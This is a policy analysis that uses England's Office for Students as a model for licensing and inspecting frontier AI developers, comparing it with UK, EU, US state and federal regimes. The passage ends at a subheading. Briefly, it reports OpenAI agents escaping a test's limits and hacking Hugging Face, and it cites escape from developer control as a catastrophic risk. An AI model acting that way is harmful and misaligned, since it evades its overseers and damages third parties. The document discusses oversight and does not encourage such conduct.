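# The Office for Students as a model for a regulator that licenses and inspects frontier AI developers

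## What the Office for Students is and why it was created

The Office for Students (OfS) is the regulator of higher education in England. Parliament created it through the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* (the 2017 Act), and it began work in January 2018. It keeps a public register of the universities, colleges and companies that have met its entry tests, sets the conditions they must keep to, and can fine, suspend or remove those that break them. It also grants and withdraws the legal right to award degrees, and it can have premises searched under a magistrate's warrant.

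Few regulators combine so many powers over entry, conduct and exit. This makes the OfS worth studying as a model for a body that would license and inspect frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Its founding documents concern only universities and colleges, so we have to infer any parallel with AI from how each power works.

A provider is any university, college or company that offers higher education courses. A registration condition is a requirement for joining the register (an initial condition) or staying on it (an ongoing condition). Degree awarding powers give a provider the legal authority to grant degrees in its own name. A college without them can still teach a degree course, but another institution must award the degree. A provider needs separate permission, called university title, to use the word "university" in its name.

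### Status and money before 2017

For centuries, the Crown or Parliament granted English universities their status one at a time. Birmingham received a Royal Charter, a formal grant from the monarch, in 1900, and an Act of Parliament separated Newcastle from Durham in 1963. The Further and Higher Education Act 1992 created a more routine path by letting the Privy Council, which formally advises the monarch, grant degree awarding powers and approve the title of university. The polytechnics became universities this way. According to Social Science Space's *Higher Education Reform*, new institutions in the 2010s waited up to six years for full degree awarding powers.

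Charters contained little about how a university should behave from year to year. The Higher Education Funding Council for England (HEFCE), which the 1992 Act also set up, influenced that behaviour through funding. Most public money for universities then came as direct grant. The *Case for creation of the Office for Students* (2016), published by the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills (BIS), then the ministry for universities, explains that HEFCE attached its requirements on quality, data, finance and governance to this grant. A university had to accept these requirements to receive the grant.

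In 2012 the government raised the cap on undergraduate fees to £9,000 a year, which shifted funding from grants to fees. Students borrowed the money from the state-owned Student Loans Company, which paid it to the provider. By 2014/15, 90 of the 130 institutions that HEFCE funded drew 15% or less of their income from grants. HEFCE lost much of its influence over them, although it kept all its powers.

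A second gap concerned "alternative providers", mostly private colleges outside the grant system. Ministers had let them offer courses that qualified for student loans, but HEFCE had no statutory power over them. BIS counted 123 of them in 2016. As a stopgap, the department itself imposed similar conditions on providers that wanted access to loans. Two regulators therefore applied separate rules to organisations that offered much the same courses, and any institution that charged higher fees also had to agree with a third body, the Office for Fair Access, on a plan for recruiting disadvantaged students.

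### The case for a market regulator

The government set out its answer in May 2016 in a White Paper (a statement of planned legislation) called *Success as a Knowledge Economy*. It treated higher education as a market in which students were now paying directly and established providers faced too little competition. It proposed making it easier for new providers to enter. They could have probationary degree awarding powers from the start, and an institution would no longer need a minimum number of students to call itself a university.

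Established providers were to get no special protection. BIS's *Higher Education and Research Bill Impact Assessment* listed the single entry gateway under "Greater Competition" and gave its purpose as a level playing field for new, high-quality providers. The policy also allowed failing universities to close. Critics at the time objected that looser criteria for degrees and titles, and a willingness to let institutions fail, put students, taxpayers and the reputation of existing universities at risk. Wonkhe, a higher education policy site, found the White Paper "impatient but confusing" and full of resentment towards the established universities.

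BIS considered extending HEFCE's remit instead of creating a new body. It rejected that option because an enlarged HEFCE would have simplified the system less, and because the department wanted an organisation that had worked for students from its first day. It also wanted providers, rather than the government, to pay most of the regulator's running costs through registration fees, saving the taxpayer an estimated £16 million to £33 million a year.

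BIS gave three reasons for regulating: students cannot easily judge a course before they buy it, and so put too little pressure on quality; too few of them could pay on entry without help; and society gains from an educated population. Only the first applies easily to AI models. BIS did not list harm to people who never enrolled. The equivalent harm would be the chief ground for licensing AI models, since a model that helps someone attack a hospital's network injures patients who never used it.

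The bill faced unusually well-placed opponents. Jo Johnson, the universities minister who took the bill through Parliament, counted some 215 members of the House of Lords with university interests, according to the Department for Education's *Memorandum to the Education Select Committee* (2022). Both Houses amended the bill heavily, and in hindsight the department thought the amendments had improved the Act. Frontier AI developers have lobbyists, but no comparable group of people who sit in the legislature because of their past service.

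People still disagree about whether the market model suits universities. Dave Phoenix, who runs the Open University, argues in *HERA 2.0* (2026) that a framework designed to make providers compete gives them little reason to cooperate, even though ministers now ask them to. Phoenix also argues that if a regulator treats the share of students who stay on a course as a sign of quality, providers will protect that number, which makes it a less informative measure. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee was blunter in its 2023 report on the OfS, *Must do better*.

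### What the 2017 Act created

The 2017 Act abolished HEFCE and the Office for Fair Access and gave the OfS most of their work, and powers that neither had held. Research funding went to a separate body, UK Research and Innovation. Part 1 of the Act deals with the OfS, and its main provisions are as follows.

| Sections of the 2017 Act | What they provide |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The OfS and its general duties, among them competition and students' interests |
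| 3–4 | The register and the procedure for joining it |
| 5–14 | Initial and ongoing registration conditions |
| 15–22 | Fines, suspension, removal from the register, voluntary departure |
| 23–28 | Assessment of quality and standards |
| 29–37 | Plans for access by disadvantaged students |
| 42–55 | Degree awarding powers: grant, variation, revocation, appeals |
| 56–60 | University title: grant, revocation, appeals |
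| 61 and Schedule 5 | Entry and search of premises with a warrant |
| 62–63 | Demands for information from unregistered providers; sharing of information |
| 68 | Monitoring of providers' financial sustainability |
| 70–74 | Registration fees and other funding |
| 75 | A published regulatory framework |

Some of these powers reach further than the table shows. The OfS's powers over degrees and titles apply even if a provider got its degree-awarding powers or title by Royal Charter, Act of Parliament or other authority before the OfS existed. Section 55 makes one exception, preserving the Archbishop of Canterbury's right to grant degrees under a statute of 1533. Section 62 also lets the OfS demand information from providers that have never applied to join the register.

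The Act leaves most of the detail to the OfS, which set out its conditions in a regulatory framework, *Securing student success*, in February 2018, two months before it began registering providers. Since then, Parliament has added powers over minimum student outcomes in 2022 and later duties on freedom of speech, and the OfS has written further conditions on matters such as sexual misconduct and subcontracted teaching.

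The OfS did not fold these changes into the main document for most of four years. It did so on 30 November 2026, in a new edition of *Securing student success* (2026), and promised to update the text at least once a year. *The OfS Has a Regulatory Spring Clean* (Greatrix, 2026) gives the new length as 344 pages, up from 221 in the previous edition. Greatrix and the lawyer Smita Jamdar had complained in June that the framework needed serious housekeeping before providers could use it. The regulator fell years behind in consolidating its own rules even though higher education changes slowly compared with AI.

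### From application to removal

A provider's path through the system has five stages.

1. **Application.** The provider chooses one of two categories. "Approved (fee cap)" opens the way to public grants and limits what the provider may charge; "Approved" gives its students access to loans, with no grants and no cap. The OfS then tests the provider against the initial conditions, which by law must be proportionate to the risk that it will fail to comply.
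2. **Registration.** The OfS enters the provider on the register and the ongoing conditions begin to bind. It can add a specific condition for one provider alone. The provider may now seek degree awarding powers and university title.
3. **Monitoring.** The provider files data and financial forecasts and reports significant events, such as the closure of a campus. Students, staff and the public can send in concerns. The OfS concentrates on the providers it thinks most likely to break a condition.
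4. **Sanction.** Informal pressure usually comes first. After that the OfS can impose a new condition or a fine, suspend access to loans or grants, and cut back or revoke degree awarding powers or university title.
5. **Removal.** The OfS can strike the provider off the register, subject to a right to make representations and to appeal. A provider can also leave by its own choice. Brit College asked to go in July 2025, four months before the OfS published its concerns about the college.

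Not every higher education provider has to register. Some colleges teach courses under franchise for a registered university without registering themselves. The government's guidance on *Franchise arrangements for higher education providers* requires those with 300 or more franchised students to register from the academic year 2028 to 2029.

Providers register because it gives them access to money. In the academic year 2024–25, registered providers received about £10.8 billion in fees paid through student loans, £10.6 billion in fees from international students, and £10.2 billion in research and other public funding that depends on registration. Only registered providers can recruit international students on student visas. The Office for Students' *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) gives these figures and puts the fees that providers pay to the OfS at around 0.1% of the income that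 registration makes available to them. A provider that loses its registration can lose most of its revenue. The OfS therefore keeps a form of the financial leverage that HEFCE had, but it now comes from access to student loans instead of grants and is set in statute.

### The regulator's size, and the question for AI

The register has "over 400" institutions with 2.3 million students between them, according to the same annual report. Ninety-five providers teach 90% of the students, while 200 small ones teach under 2%. On 31 March 2026 the OfS employed the equivalent of 523 full-time staff, up from 475 a year before, or roughly 1.3 for each provider. Its operating costs in 2025–26 were £51.0 million, of which registration fees covered £32.5 million and the Department for Education supplied £16.7 million. The OfS also passed on £1,387 million in grants, which are not part of the cost of regulating.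 Universities think they pay too much. When the department consulted on the fee structure in 2026, they called for a complete overhaul and said the proposals failed to show value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS fee reforms ‘should better hold regulator to account’* (2026).

An AI regulator would oversee a handful of companies, several of them far richer than any English university and most with headquarters abroad. They do not depend on student loans or any public subsidy that a regulator could withdraw. A degree is worth something partly because the law restricts who may grant one, whereas a model's abilities stay the same whatever a regulator decides about the company that trained it. An AI licence would therefore have to work as a prohibition. Developers could not lawfully train, use or release a covered model without official permission, and the regulator would need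 penalties and a way to find out who was ignoring the ban.

On the other hand, fining a company or searching its office does not obviously depend on a student loan system, and conditions that tighten with risk might suit a small group of powerful companies better than they suit 400 varied colleges. We therefore have to ask whether each power works because of something specific to higher education or would also work on a frontier AI developer.

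## What powers governments have over frontier AI developers at the end of 2026

No statute in the UK, the European Union or the United States requires frontier AI developers to pass a test before training or releasing a model. Governments' other powers vary widely. In the UK, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models with the developers' consent. The EU's AI Act of 2024 includes rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI. At the federal level, the United States has a bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

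The table compares them with the OfS.

| Regime | Status | Control entry | Demand information | Inspect or test | Stop a release | Withdraw a model in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfS (universities) | In force | Yes, through the register | Yes | Yes, including search with a warrant | Equivalent: can refuse degree awarding powers | Equivalent: can revoke them |
| UK: AISI | Voluntary | No | No | Only if the developer agrees | No | No |
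| EU AI Act | In force | No, notification only | Yes | Yes | No advance veto, but can restrict availability | Yes |
| California, New York, Illinois | Enacted | No | Yes, mainly safety frameworks and incident reports | Limited to checking what developers disclose | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yearly filing, with no test to pass | Yes | Yes, through licensed private verifiers | Only for an imminent catastrophic risk | Only for an imminent catastrophic risk |
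| White House Accord | Voluntary | No | No | By auditors the companies hire | No | No |

An OfS-style body would add the power to refuse a licence to a developer that did not show it met set conditions. It could later tighten those conditions, fine the developer, or suspend or revoke its licence, and an ordinary breach would be enough to justify action. The European Commission already has several of these later powers. The FRONTIER Act would let the US government stop a model, but only in an emergency.

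### The United Kingdom: testing by consent

AISI has no legal right to see a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), praised AISI's expertise but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Because cooperation is voluntary, a developer may decline to share a new model before release or to disclose an incident. If AISI thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer decides what to do.

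The Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that other British regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block a release that poses unacceptable risks. Existing law applies mainly when someone uses a system. An employer that screens job applicants with a faulty model may therefore be held responsible for the result, while the company that trained the model is not.

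Successive governments chose this arrangement. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces it through a series of policy papers that favoured existing regulators and light rules on how AI is used. In 2021, ministers acknowledged that sector regulators might overlap or contradict one another. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 increased concern about the models themselves. In 2023 the government set up AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, but did not regulate the development of frontier models.

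In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new UK government promised legislation covering the developers of the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, it had not introduced a dedicated AI bill (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

AISI's access to models therefore depends on negotiation. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament on 12 October 2026 that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to keep that access. The talks included a meeting of developers at Dumfries House in Scotland and discussions at the United Nations in New York. According to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, AISI has more than 100 technical specialists and was by then testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The talks succeeded, but AISI is in a weak position to press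 a developer that resists because it needs ministers to secure its access, whereas the OfS can demand information by law.

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan in September to ask which reporting requirements covered such incidents, whether voluntary commitments were still enough, and how confident the government was in the developers' own safety tests (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In the October statement, Narayan promised a plan for responding to serious incidents and possible changes to a cyber security bill already before Parliament, but no general power over developers.

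On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that humans must stay in control of AI and proposed four principles: control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification, and AI for good. AISI had warned in a letter received the day before that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

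Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the laboratories, which would resemble inspection if the experts had a right to be there and to report what they found. Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham described the principles as the start of a conversation about global guardrails, and Britain plans to pursue them during its 2027 G20 presidency.

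### The European Union: powers once a model is on the market

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Only the Commission, acting through its AI Office, enforces these rules.

A developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a "systemic risk", broadly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the Commission of such a model within two weeks, but the Commission cannot delay the release while it considers the notification. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

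Under Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If these do not settle whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluators can ask for access to the model, including its source code, through its programming interface or other technical means. The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

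The Act words this last step as a request, but under Article 101 a developer that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to a developer that withholds information or refuses access for an evaluation. None of these articles lets officials enter a developer's offices.

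In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its main proposal on AI was to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. The Commission also wanted the AI Office to supervise systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. It did not propose to move the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on the models themselves.

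Of the regimes in the table, the AI Act provides the widest powers now in force over frontier models, but it still lets the developer decide when a model is ready for release. The Commission must find a problem and establish its grounds before it can act, and by then millions of people may be using the model. An entry test would shift the burden of proof to the developer.

### California, New York and Illinois: disclosure

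The three state laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a developer's own account of how it will identify and control severe risks. California's law, SB 53, came first and influenced the other two. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

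Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so fast that detailed rules may soon be wrong, but waiting for better evidence leaves the public exposed. California therefore lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies a way to check their claims. The government can write firmer rules later, as it learns about the risks. The American Enterprise Institute also favours starting with mandatory transparency, because prescriptive rules cannot keep up with the technology.

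The OfS writes the registration conditions that universities have to meet, whereas under California's SB 53 developers write their own frameworks. A developer can therefore comply by promising little and keeping those promises. Published commitments do give state officials a standard to hold the company to, but an official who thinks a commitment is too weak cannot use SB 53 to keep the model off the market.

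The law's effect will also depend on choices California is still making. According to Singer and colleagues, these include which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials should sort through incident reports.

### The FRONTIER Act: a bill that licenses the verifiers

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It is still a bill, so none of its powers exist yet. It would create a register, a licence and a power to stop a model, although it combines them differently from the 2017 Act.

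The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its heavier duties depend on the developer's size. Both financial tests cover the previous three years.

| Category | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model; report critical incidents |
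| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly filing; published safety framework; yearly outside audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

#### A register without an entry test

Under section 4(k), a large frontier developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it had a current filing and had paid a fee. The government would publish a list of developers that had filed, similar to the OfS's register, but the filing would contain only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The developer would not have to show that its models are safe or its managers competent, and the bill does not provide for refusing a complete filing on those grounds.

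The penalty for operating without a filing is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. A company in this category has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, so the fine alone would do little to deter it. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction, which would matter more. The government would mainly learn from the filing which developers exist and who owns them. This is useful, but a developer would not have to prove that it is fit to operate to be listed.

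#### Private inspectors with a public licence

The bill would license the organisations that assess developers, rather than the developers themselves. A very large developer would have to hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and give it timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifier would assess the models the company uses internally as well as those it releases. It would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any point.

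To pass the test, a developer must have reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These incidents include a model helping to create a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A verifier would have to weigh benefits against risks on this scale, which is a political judgement as well as a technical one.

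When a verifier finds a weakness, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate, which goes to the government. Section 5 sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaches such as denying access or failing to report. It sets no penalty for rejecting a recommended correction, but the Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. The effect of a bad assessment would depend largely on those rules.

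This design lets the government draw on private expertise, which it may struggle to hire. Its weakness is that developers choose the organisation that judges them. The bill tries to limit this danger by requiring verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not carry out. However, verifiers would be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

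#### Emergency orders

Section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary decision that the risk is imminent. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this if there is no time. The order takes effect on delivery and lasts no more than 45 days.
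2. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. **Final order.** The Secretary can then issue an order for 90 days, with written reasons, and renew it for up to 90 days at a time on a fresh finding.
4. **Court review.** A federal court in Washington can review the final order, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. Apart from constitutional claims, no court can intervene at the provisional stage.

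An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it by making small changes. The penalty for breaching an order is up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. These penalties are far heavier than those for failing to file.

Section 8 would cover only "imminent" catastrophic risk, so the Secretary could not use it to suspend a model if a verifier concluded that the developer's controls were deteriorating but no disaster was near. The OfS can add a condition or suspend a provider's access to funding well before the point of closure, because its powers apply when a provider breaches a condition. The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic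 risk.

Section 9 would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting, the areas that the laws of California, New York and Illinois cover. Nor could states require a developer to obtain certification, registration or other approval aimed at catastrophic risk. If Congress passed the bill as introduced, a state could not set up an OfS-style entry test for these risks.

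### The White House Accord: auditors by agreement

The companies that signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026 made voluntary commitments. In early December, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported the first firm deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

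The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards. An audit may still reveal problems that a company has missed or ignored. But the companies never needed a permission, so the government cannot use the Accord to take one away if a company dismisses its auditor or leaves the agreement, whereas HEFCE, the OfS's predecessor, could at least withhold a grant.

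### Proposals for a British regulator

Two parliamentary committees and a group of researchers have proposed something closer to the OfS. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has given the most detailed diagnosis. It opened its inquiry with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind responded at the same session (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

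On 18 November 2026, the committee reported ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. We added the comparison with the OfS in the right-hand column.

| Gap the committee identified | Closest OfS power |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Registration conditions |
| No statutory access to models | Demands for information; search with a warrant |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Assessment of quality and standards |
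| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | None |
| No proof of safety before release | Initial conditions for joining the register |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Duty to report significant events |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Suspension, removal and revocation |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | None |
| Inadequate liability and redress | None among its main powers |
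| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Staff can send in concerns, though this is not legal protection |

The OfS has a rough counterpart for most of the list, but copying the OfS would leave gaps on the rest. A university poses little risk to students before it enrols any, whereas a developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. An AI regulator that examined only releases would miss that period. "Irreversible release" mainly means publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then copy them, so a regulator that later withdrew its approval could not recall the copies. For these models, testing before release matters more than being able to revoke approval.

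The committee called for a regulator separate from AISI, with power to halt training as well as releases. AISI's work relies on voluntary cooperation and on its ability to attract skilled staff, and the committee wants to protect both. Developers might share less with AISI's scientists if the same organisation could punish them for what it learned. But a separate regulator would need enough expertise of its own to understand AISI's findings and act on them quickly.

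*Guardrails for growth* recommends combining targeted rules with a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. Its summary does not mention a licence. A developer under a duty to prevent harm can start work without permission, and is held responsible if it fails to prevent harm. But a regulator that could require proof of safety before release, and halt a model without it, would have much of the practical power of a licensing body.

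The committee also recognised that Parliament's power is limited because companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Ritchie and colleagues similarly argue that the UK has neither America's direct hold over the industry nor the EU's ability to shape markets. A British regulator might deny a foreign developer access to British customers, but would find it much harder to stop that developer from training a model abroad.

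Ritchie and colleagues propose a "flexible, principles-based regulator" for the most advanced AI development. Under principles-based regulation, the law states an aim, such as keeping a model under control, and leaves developers some choice over how to achieve it. The regulator can then change its expectations without waiting for a new Act. The OfS has similar freedom, but its long framework shows that a flexible statute does not guarantee simple rules. The paper's outline of the proposal does not include a licence.

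The Joint Committee on Human Rights comes nearest to proposing such a regulator. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new, single independent regulator set up by statute, with powers to issue codes of practice, require transparency and punish wrongdoing. Rijo reports that the regulator could also take systems off the market. AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them, and the most dangerous uses would be illegal.

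The proposed ban extends to very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including those that could escape effective human control. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, has separately proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the superintelligence ban, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

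Prior approval is in substance a licence, since supplying a high-risk system without it would be unlawful. The OfS registers a provider once and then supervises the whole organisation, whereas the Joint Committee would have a regulator approve each new high-risk system, and perhaps each major update. The high-risk category is also much wider than frontier AI, because a fairly simple tool for profiling prisoners or recognising faces in the street can threaten someone's rights, so the regulator could spend most of its time on organisations that have never trained a frontier model.

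## Promoting competition and protecting students in one body

A regulator that can refuse a licence also affects how much competition a market has. If the OfS admits new colleges readily, students get more choice, but some may enrol on a bad course. A more demanding test would protect them better, but perhaps only established universities could pass it. Section 2 of the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* requires the OfS to consider both dangers, along with several other matters, and lets it decide how much weight to give each.

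### Nine duties and no ranking

The 2017 Act began with seven general duties. Parliament added free speech and academic freedom through a separate Act in 2023.

| The OfS must have regard to | Detail in section 2 |
|---|---|
| Institutional autonomy | Providers' freedom to manage themselves, design courses, appoint staff and admit students |
| Free speech | The need to promote its importance, within the law |
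| Academic freedom | The need to protect it for academic staff |
| Quality, choice and opportunities | Choice covers types of provider, courses and ways of studying |
| Competition | Only where it serves students and employers, and alongside the benefits of collaboration |
| Value for money | No further detail |
| Equality of opportunity | Access to higher education and participation in it |
| Its own resources | Efficient, effective and economic use |
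| Good regulatory practice | Transparent, accountable, proportionate and consistent action, only where needed |

To "have regard to" a need means to consider it when making a decision, so the OfS does not have to achieve any of these aims. In a 2022 briefing on free speech, it said that its duty to have regard to institutional autonomy did not require it to protect that autonomy. If a university challenged a decision, a court could ask whether the OfS had genuinely considered the university's autonomy, but would normally let the regulator decide how much weight to give it.

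The Act gives no reason for leaving the duties unranked. They are probably unranked partly because the OfS inherited work from two older bodies, each with its own aims, at a time when ministers wanted more competition. David Behan's government-commissioned *Independent Review of the Office for Students* (2024) records complaints that Parliament had too little time to examine how all these functions would fit together.

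There is also a practical case for the list. Susan Lapworth, the OfS's chief executive in 2023, told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that there was "no hierarchy" in it and that this gave the regulator useful flexibility. The OfS gave quality and choice more weight than autonomy when it rewrote its quality requirements, but Lapworth said it put autonomy first when it introduced a special condition during the pandemic.

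The committee thought this freedom had made the OfS's objectives confusing. It also worried about accountability, having heard from Shakespeare Martineau, a law firm that works with universities, that the OfS could satisfy its duties merely by saying it had thought about them. The committee asked the OfS to explain, whenever it changed its framework, how it had taken its duties into account, and asked ministers to consider making it demonstrate this.

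The OfS now explains its decisions more fully, at least the large ones. Its *Future approach to quality regulation* (2026) goes through all nine duties and names the four to which the OfS gave most weight: quality and choice, equality of opportunity, its own resources, and good regulatory practice. The OfS considered free speech and academic freedom less relevant. Readers can see how the OfS weighed its duties, but they still have no rule for judging whether it should have weighed them differently.

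### What "market regulator" means

Jo Johnson, the former universities minister, described the OfS to the Lords committee as "a market regulator". He meant a regulator that would serve students and let new providers challenge established universities, rather than one that looks after the businesses already in the market.

Under section 3 of the Higher Education and Research Act 2017, the OfS must register any higher education provider that makes a proper application and meets the initial conditions. It cannot refuse a provider because a city already has enough universities or because an existing one would lose students.

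Behan, however, called the market a "quasi-market" because universities and students choose each other, and because the government caps the price of a domestic undergraduate course and lends students the money to pay it. The OfS has no general power to limit fees and can only enforce the limits that the 2017 Act allows.

The OfS does not enforce competition law. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) does, and it can investigate cartels and abuses of a dominant position under the Competition Act 1998 and review mergers under the Enterprise Act 2002. Some industry regulators, such as Ofcom for communications and Ofgem for energy, share the CMA's powers over cartels and dominance in their own sectors, but Parliament did not give the OfS these powers.

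| Problem | Who can act |
|---|---|
| Two universities agree to fix their fees | CMA |
| A merger would leave students with too little choice | CMA |
| A provider breaks a registration condition | OfS |
| A student contract contains unfair terms | CMA or Trading Standards under consumer law; OfS if the provider has also broken a condition |
| One student wants a complaint settled | The provider, then the Office of the Independent Adjudicator |

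The OfS promotes competition indirectly, by deciding what a new provider must prove, publishing ratings that help students choose, and setting conditions on growth. If the largest universities secretly agreed to divide up the market, the OfS would have to leave the competition case to the CMA.

### Protecting students as consumers

Consumer law treats paying students much like other customers, but few customers are in such a weak position. Behan noted that a degree is likely to be the largest contract a new undergraduate has ever entered. Many students are young, and they cannot easily switch courses if the teaching disappoints them.

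The OfS protects students partly through registration conditions. Section 13 of the Act gives examples of what these may cover, including quality and plans for protecting students if a course closes. Consumer law is not among them, but the list is open-ended. Condition C1 in the OfS's original framework required providers to pay due regard to guidance on consumer law when writing their policies and contracts. In August 2025 the OfS introduced condition C5, a broader test for new applicants of whether they treat students fairly.

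These conditions let the OfS act against a provider's registration, but they do not let it enforce consumer law. Only a court can decide that a provider has broken that law. When the OfS sees a suspicious contract or advertisement, it can refer the matter to National Trading Standards, which examines every referral and can pursue a case.

#### The Irshad Trust case

The Irshad Trust, which trades as The Islamic College, taught courses "validated" by Middlesex University, meaning that Middlesex approved the courses and awarded the degrees. The dates below come from the Office for Students' *OfS referral to Trading Standards* (2026).

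| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | Middlesex tells the OfS that the partnership will end |
| October 2023 | The last group of students on Middlesex-validated courses starts |
| January 2024 | The partnership ends for new students |
| June 2024 | A review of the college's website finds misleading claims |
| June 2025 | The OfS refers the college to National Trading Standards |
| August 2026 | The OfS publishes the outcome |

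After the partnership ended, the college's website still offered a Middlesex degree. It also advertised "BA-equivalent" and "MA-equivalent" courses and suggested that students on them could get state loans, which they could not, because no university had validated the courses. A student might have spent years on such a course and finished without a recognised degree.

National Trading Standards also found that the college's terms were hard to locate and its refund policy unclear. It thought the problems might breach two consumer protection Acts and advised the college to correct them. According to *Irshad Trust*, the Office for Students' student guide to the case, the college removed the misleading references, took down its listings on UCAS (the national admissions service), and rewrote its refund policy.

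The outcome helped future applicants without a court case, but it took a long time. The OfS made the referral a year after the website review and published the result 14 months after that, although the college may have corrected its pages sooner. Applicants who read the website in the meantime could have made an expensive mistake.

Other cases have followed a similar course. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the London School of Science and Technology changed contract terms about extra costs after a referral, and the OfS took no further action. The OfS has also referred several institutions over clauses about strikes, as it announced in *OfS refers institutions to National Trading Standards to investigate concerns*.

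Behan recommended in 2024 that the OfS receive its own consumer enforcement powers, but it was still relying on referrals in the Irshad case. Its agreement with National Trading Standards runs only until 2027, although the two bodies may renew it, according to the Office for Students' *Student contract terms amended at a higher education provider*.

### Where the duties conflict

#### New providers

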